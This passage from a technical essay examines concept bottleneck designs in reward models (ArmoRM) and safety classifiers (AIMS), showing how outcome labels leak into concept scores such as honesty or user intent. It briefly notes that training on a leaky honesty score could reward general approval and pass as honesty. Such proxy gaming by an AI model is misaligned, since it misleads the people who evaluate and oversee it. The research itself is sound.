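3. They froze that layer too and trained a small gating network on ten preference datasets. From the prompt alone, the gate computes 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the attribute scores.

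Two answers to the same prompt get the same weights, so the difference between their rewards is

g(x) · ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, g gives the weights and r the attribute scores. Information about the answers can affect the comparison only through those scores, which makes ArmoRM a true bottleneck.

Most of the attributes were correlated with verbosity. To keep the reward from favouring long answers, Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score. They chose the multiple so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on one dataset, UltraFeedback. As with the decorrelation penalty on side channels, zero correlation does not rule out every effect of length.

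ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better of two answers. The model that supplied ArmoRM's trunk scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Some of ArmoRM's gain over its trunk model may come from additional training data rather than from the attributes.

ArmoRM follows the staged order, but outcome information can still reach its concept scores in two ways. First, its trunk had already learned to predict preferences. Second, some of its concept labels are overall judgments, including an "overall score" from UltraFeedback and an "overall quality" rating from another dataset. Developers derive UltraFeedback's preference labels from its ratings, using either the overall score or the average of the other four. Wang and colleagues did not test the attribute scores individually or train a joint version for comparison, so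 their results do not show whether the "honesty" score, for example, measures honesty.

This matters when others use the scores separately. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes training a small language model on pairs of ArmoRM attributes, such as honesty and safety, and evaluating it on five of ArmoRM's own scores. If the honesty score partly measured general approval, training would reward approval, and the resulting increase in the score would be mistaken for greater honesty.

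A later study, *reward-lens* (2026), compares ArmoRM with Skywork, a reward model with a single output, by finding the layer at which the preference for one answer reaches half its final strength. This happened about 90% of the way through the network in Skywork and earlier on average in ArmoRM, where the layer also varied much more between pairs of answers. The paper attributes these differences to ArmoRM's multiple objectives, but the two models also have different base models, and the test does not check what each attribute score means.

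### A reward model trained jointly

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) explicitly apply the concept bottleneck design in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*. Their model also multiplies concept scores by weights computed from the prompt, but they train both parts together, weighting the concept and preference losses equally. Their experiments use the UltraFeedback dataset. They were concerned that ArmoRM's trunk had learned from the same preference data, so they took their input embeddings from LLaMA-2 7B, a language model released before UltraFeedback.

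A judge based on GPT-4o compared each pair of answers on ten concepts, including correctness, safety and readability. Laguna and colleagues then computed the preference labels as a linear combination of those concept labels. The ten concepts therefore fully determine the preference labels, which removes one of the main causes of leakage. But the experiment cannot show how the model would behave on real human preferences, which may depend on things the concepts omit.

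The main experiment compares ways of choosing which concept labels to buy when labels are expensive. The best method chose the labels expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. It improved concept accuracy faster than random choice, while preference accuracy stayed about the same. But buying labels selectively makes joint training riskier, because the preference loss determines more of the scores when concept labels are scarce.

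The concepts were already easy to read from the embeddings of the newer Llama-3 8B, and extra concept labels hardly helped. Laguna and colleagues suspect that Llama-3 was exposed to UltraFeedback during training. A stronger language model might also represent correctness and readability better without exposure to the dataset, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Concept bottleneck language models

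In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built one model that classifies text and another that generates it. For the classifier, ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, and a separate model scores how similar each text is to each concept. Sun and colleagues first train the language model and a concept layer to match those scores, then fit a sparse linear outcome head to the concept layer's outputs.

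Before training the concept layer, however, they use the class labels to edit the concept labels. If ChatGPT proposed a concept for one class and a text belongs to another, they set that concept's label to zero for that text. For example, if "amazing flavours" is a concept for positive restaurant reviews, a negative review that praises the food but complains about the price gets a zero for it. After this correction, only concepts proposed for the text's own class can have non-zero labels, so those labels reveal the outcome.

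| Dataset | Without correction | With correction | Ordinary fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The correction closes most or all of the gap to the ordinary model. Sun and colleagues describe it as fixing inaccurate labels, and it probably does improve some of them. But outcome accuracy would also rise if the concept scores just became better at encoding the class, so the uncorrected column is the fairer estimate of what staged training achieves here.

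Removing the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model labeled 79% of those reviews as mentioning that something was overpriced. The other 21% may be the language model's labeling errors, or the concept's score may have come to represent complaints in general.

The text generator needs information that no list of concepts covers, so it has a side channel of unlabelled units beside the concept layer. Sun and colleagues train everything jointly. To keep the unlabelled units from copying the concepts, they add an adversarial linear classifier that predicts the concepts from those units. The classifier learns to predict the concepts accurately, while the units learn to make its predictions uniform. The developer discards the classifier after training.

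To test the effect, they set one concept to a high value and the others to zero, generated text, and had another model check whether the text matched that concept.

| Dataset | Number of concepts | Success without adversary | Success with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 69% | 95% |
| AG News | 4 | 52% | 85% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 21% | 76% |

Concept accuracy was almost the same in both versions, so it did not reveal that the unlabelled units were undermining control. Sun and colleagues call the results without the adversary close to random, which is true for the film reviews but not for DBpedia, where chance is about 7%. A linear adversary can miss a copy stored in a non-linear form, but the generator's final layer is also linear, so it can make only limited use of such a copy.

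They also trained a chatbot with units for harmful and harmless requests and for toxic and harmless replies. It detected harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy. We can infer little about leakage from that figure, and the mixture of test data may have been easy, since much larger models make many mistakes on public tests of harmful requests.

Other language-based designs do not train the concept layer on the outcome loss. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) trains its concept layer independently to reduce leakage, and penalises similarity between the concept embedding and the unlabelled embedding. *Chat-CBM* (2025), which pairs an image concept model with a frozen language model, also trains its concept and label predictors independently when concept labels are available.

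### Predicting intent before harm

AIMS, a dataset for safety classifiers, adds a written description of the user's intent between the prompt and the harm label. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, collected 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts that an earlier classifier had found hard to judge. Each annotator wrote one sentence on what the user wanted and then rated the harm. Annotators had instructions not to reduce the intent to a classification label, but the same person supplied both, so an annotator's view that a prompt was harmful could influence how they described the intent.

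The simplest training method fine-tunes a language model to write the intent and then the label, with no part trained first and frozen. During training, the model predicts each label with the human-written intent in its context. This resembles independent training, except that the same weights produce both outputs. The prompt also stays in context when the model predicts the label, so it acts as a large side channel and the intent is not a bottleneck.

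Three further methods build on the annotations.

- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. Starting from the fine-tuned model, one version rejects intents that led to the wrong harm label. Another rejects intents that led to the right label but misdescribed the user's goal.
- Distillation trains a smaller model on reasoning written by a larger one. The larger model receives the correct harm label and, in the best version, the human-written intent.
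- Reinforcement learning starts from the original language model, samples 16 outputs per prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One version scores only the format and harm label, and the other also scores the intent.

The table shows the average F1 score for detecting harmful prompts on five external tests.

| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.749 |
| Fine-tuning on intent and label | 0.792 |
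| DPO, rejecting intents with wrong labels | 0.812 |
| DPO, rejecting unfaithful intents | 0.809 |
| Distillation with human intents | 0.822 |
| Reinforcement learning, label only | 0.818 |
| Reinforcement learning, label and intent | 0.836 |

All rows use Llama-3.1-8B except distillation, which uses the larger Gemma-3-12B. The best existing safety classifier in the comparison scored 0.809, and the best general model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.815. The DPO figures come from the best of ten runs, selected on separate validation data. The two DPO versions averaged 0.795 and 0.786 over all ten runs, so neither clearly improved on fine-tuning.

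Harm labels shape the intent descriptions in several of these methods. The first version of DPO rejects an intent description because of the verdict that followed it, even if the description was accurate. The scoring rule in reinforcement learning has the same problem for outputs with the correct format and a reasonable length.

| Output | Label-only reward | Label-and-intent reward |
|---|---|---|
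| Accurate intent, right label | 1 | 1 |
| Inaccurate intent, right label | 1 | 0.1 |
| Accurate intent, wrong label | 0 | 0 |

The intent reward discourages inaccurate descriptions, but neither version rewards an accurate description followed by a wrong label. The intent reward also depends on a language model to judge whether two intents match. On a sample of 100, the model's decisions about which intents to reject matched an expert's 74% of the time, while two people agreed 80% of the time.

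In one example, DPO changed how the model described a prompt's intent. The prompt asked for a lecture on a hypothetical substance that resembled the poison ricin but was safe. The fine-tuned model left ricin out of its description and labelled the prompt safe. After DPO based on wrong labels, its description mentioned the poison but no longer said that the substance was hypothetical, and it labelled the prompt harmful, as the annotator had. Both changes to the description favoured the correct label, although the second made the description less accurate.

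In other cases, training changed the verdict without changing the model's description of the intent. Both models described one request as "impersonate a data scientist", but the fine-tuned model labeled it harmful and the model trained by reinforcement learning labeled it safe. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that training can also improve the step from intent to label. The intent description may be clean in these cases, but it does not explain the verdict by itself.

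A classifier can instead define the verdict in terms of intent. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026) sorts posts on a social network for AI agents into five types of intent, such as spam and subtle promotion, and counts only "organic contribution" as benign. The outcome head is then a fixed rule that needs no training. This design works only if intent is enough to determine the right verdict, and anyone who labels the intent is also choosing the verdict.

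### When an intent score becomes a block score

Suppose a safety classifier first predicts whether the user intends harm and then decides whether to block the request. Its policy is to block any request whose answer would be dangerous, whatever the user intends. It therefore blocks a toxicology student's question about how to make a poison, but allows a question about bus times from someone who wants revenge on a neighbour.

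The table shows 100 invented requests. The staged head is idealized and responds only to intent. In joint training, the outcome head multiplies the intent logit by 2, as in the earlier knee example, and the network can adjust each score freely.

| Request | Number | Decision | Staged | Joint, λ = 1 | Joint, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm intended, dangerous answer | 20 | block | 0.90 | near 1 | near 1 |
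| Harm intended, harmless answer | 5 | allow | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| No harm intended, dangerous answer | 15 | block | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| No harm intended, harmless answer | 60 | allow | 0.10 | near 0 | near 0 |

With λ = 1, the rounded intent score matches the block decision for all 100 requests. It has become a second block score, and it is high for the student even though she doesn't intend harm. If the company suspends accounts with high intent scores, she could lose hers for asking a question in good faith.

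With λ = 3, every intent score rounds to the correct value, but each of the four scores still occurs with only one decision. The score therefore fully determines the decision, which has 0.93 bits of information, of which true intent provides only 0.21.

| Check | Staged | Joint, λ = 1 | Joint, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent accuracy on all requests | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Intent accuracy where intent and decision disagree | 100% | 0% | 100% |
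| Information about the decision beyond true intent | 0 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Student's score if the policy starts to allow her question | unchanged | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 |

Overall intent accuracy is a weak check because most harmful requests come from people who intend harm. If intent and decision disagreed on only 2 requests in 100, the model with λ = 1 would still be 98% accurate on intent. A test set therefore needs many requests like the student's and the angry neighbour's, labelled for intent by people who do not know the decision.

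A developer can check most directly whether block decisions are shaping the intent scores by relabeling the decisions under a different policy, retraining the model and comparing the scores on the same requests. The intent behind the requests has not changed, so a large systematic shift means that the decisions are shaping the scores. Unless the old decisions influenced its trunk or concept labels, a staged concept head passes this check automatically, because the developer does not retrain it.

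A reviewer's correction can expose the same fault. If she changes the student's intent from 0.60 to "no", the joint model allows a request that the policy blocks. Staged training would not solve this, because intent alone does not determine the decision and the model also needs the concept "the answer would be dangerous". Adding that concept completes the set and makes joint training much less likely to distort the intent score.

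For written descriptions of intent like those in AIMS, a developer could show people only the descriptions and ask them to guess the verdict. If they guess better from the model's descriptions than from descriptions written by people who did not assign the verdict, the model's wording probably contains extra information about the verdict. A developer could also keep the prompt fixed and swap the description to measure how much the verdict depends on it. Ferrao and colleagues already ask their model for a label after fixing the intent, so they could use the same procedure for this test.

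### What existing comparisons leave out

*Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability* (Kenny and Shah, 2024) describes a real classifier, similar to the invented one, that decides from written accounts who was liable for a car accident. One of its eight concepts, "insured vehicle liable", nearly repeats the outcome "liable". The method starts with a language model already trained on the outcome, then trains on the concept and outcome losses together. An expert fixed the sign of each concept's effect, so evidence that the insured driver was liable could only raise the predicted liability. This constraint makes the outcome head use the concepts sensibly, but it does not stop liability labels from raising the concept score.

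Kenny and Shah's best model for detecting concepts ranked the right concept first 45.9% of the time and classified liability with 60.8% accuracy, compared with 68.7% for the original language model. A version that processed each sentence in context reached 66.3% on liability but only 19.8% on concepts. Both used joint training, so the difference comes from how they process the text. Kenny and Shah did not train a staged version.

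None of the work on reward models and safety classifiers described here compares staged and joint training on the same architecture and data. The closest evidence for text comes from Moreau and colleagues, who tested several concept models on two topic-classification datasets. CTL is the concept-task leakage score.

| Model | AG News accuracy | AG News CTL | DBpedia accuracy | DBpedia CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
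| Independent | 86.6% | 0.028 | 97.3% | 0.027 |
| Label-free, joint | 91.0% | 0.212 | 99.2% | 0.383 |
| CT-CBM, joint | 91.0% | 0.244 | 99.3% | 0.448 |
| f-CBM, joint with leakage loss | 90.6% | 0.005 | 99.2% | 0.003 |

The two joint models without a leakage loss were 2 to 4 points more accurate than the independent model and leaked far more. The models also differ in other ways, including their concept losses and, for CT-CBM, the choice of concepts. Moreau and colleagues say that staged training combines the drawbacks of the other two schemes, but they did not test a staged model here.

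The AIMS data would allow a direct test. A developer could train one model to write intents from the human descriptions alone, freeze it, and train a second model to predict harm from the first model's descriptions, without access to the prompt. Comparing this with a version that trains the two models jointly would show how much accuracy the harm labels add and how much they change the descriptions.
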